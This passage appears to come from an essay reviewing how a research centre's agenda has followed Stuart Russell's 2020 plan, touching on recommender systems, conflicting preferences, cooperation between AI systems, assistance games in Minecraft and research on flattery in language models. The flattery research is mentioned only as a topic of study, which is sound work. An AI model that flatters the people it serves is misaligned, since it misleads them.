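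Most of the newer subjects also fit the 2020 plan. Two years before ChatGPT, it already covered recommender systems, conflicting preferences, cooperation between AI systems and the ways machines change what people want. Work on flattery in language models and on handing over control is more recent. This suggests that the centre widened its agenda while a smaller group continued the original work.

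The centre has been less successful by the standard Russell set in 2020, which was to show that the new model could replace the old one in practice. Of the products he named, recommender systems received the most attention, but the papers listed in 2023 are mainly about measuring and reducing the harm existing ones do. Its largest demonstration of an assistance game is still the one in Minecraft.
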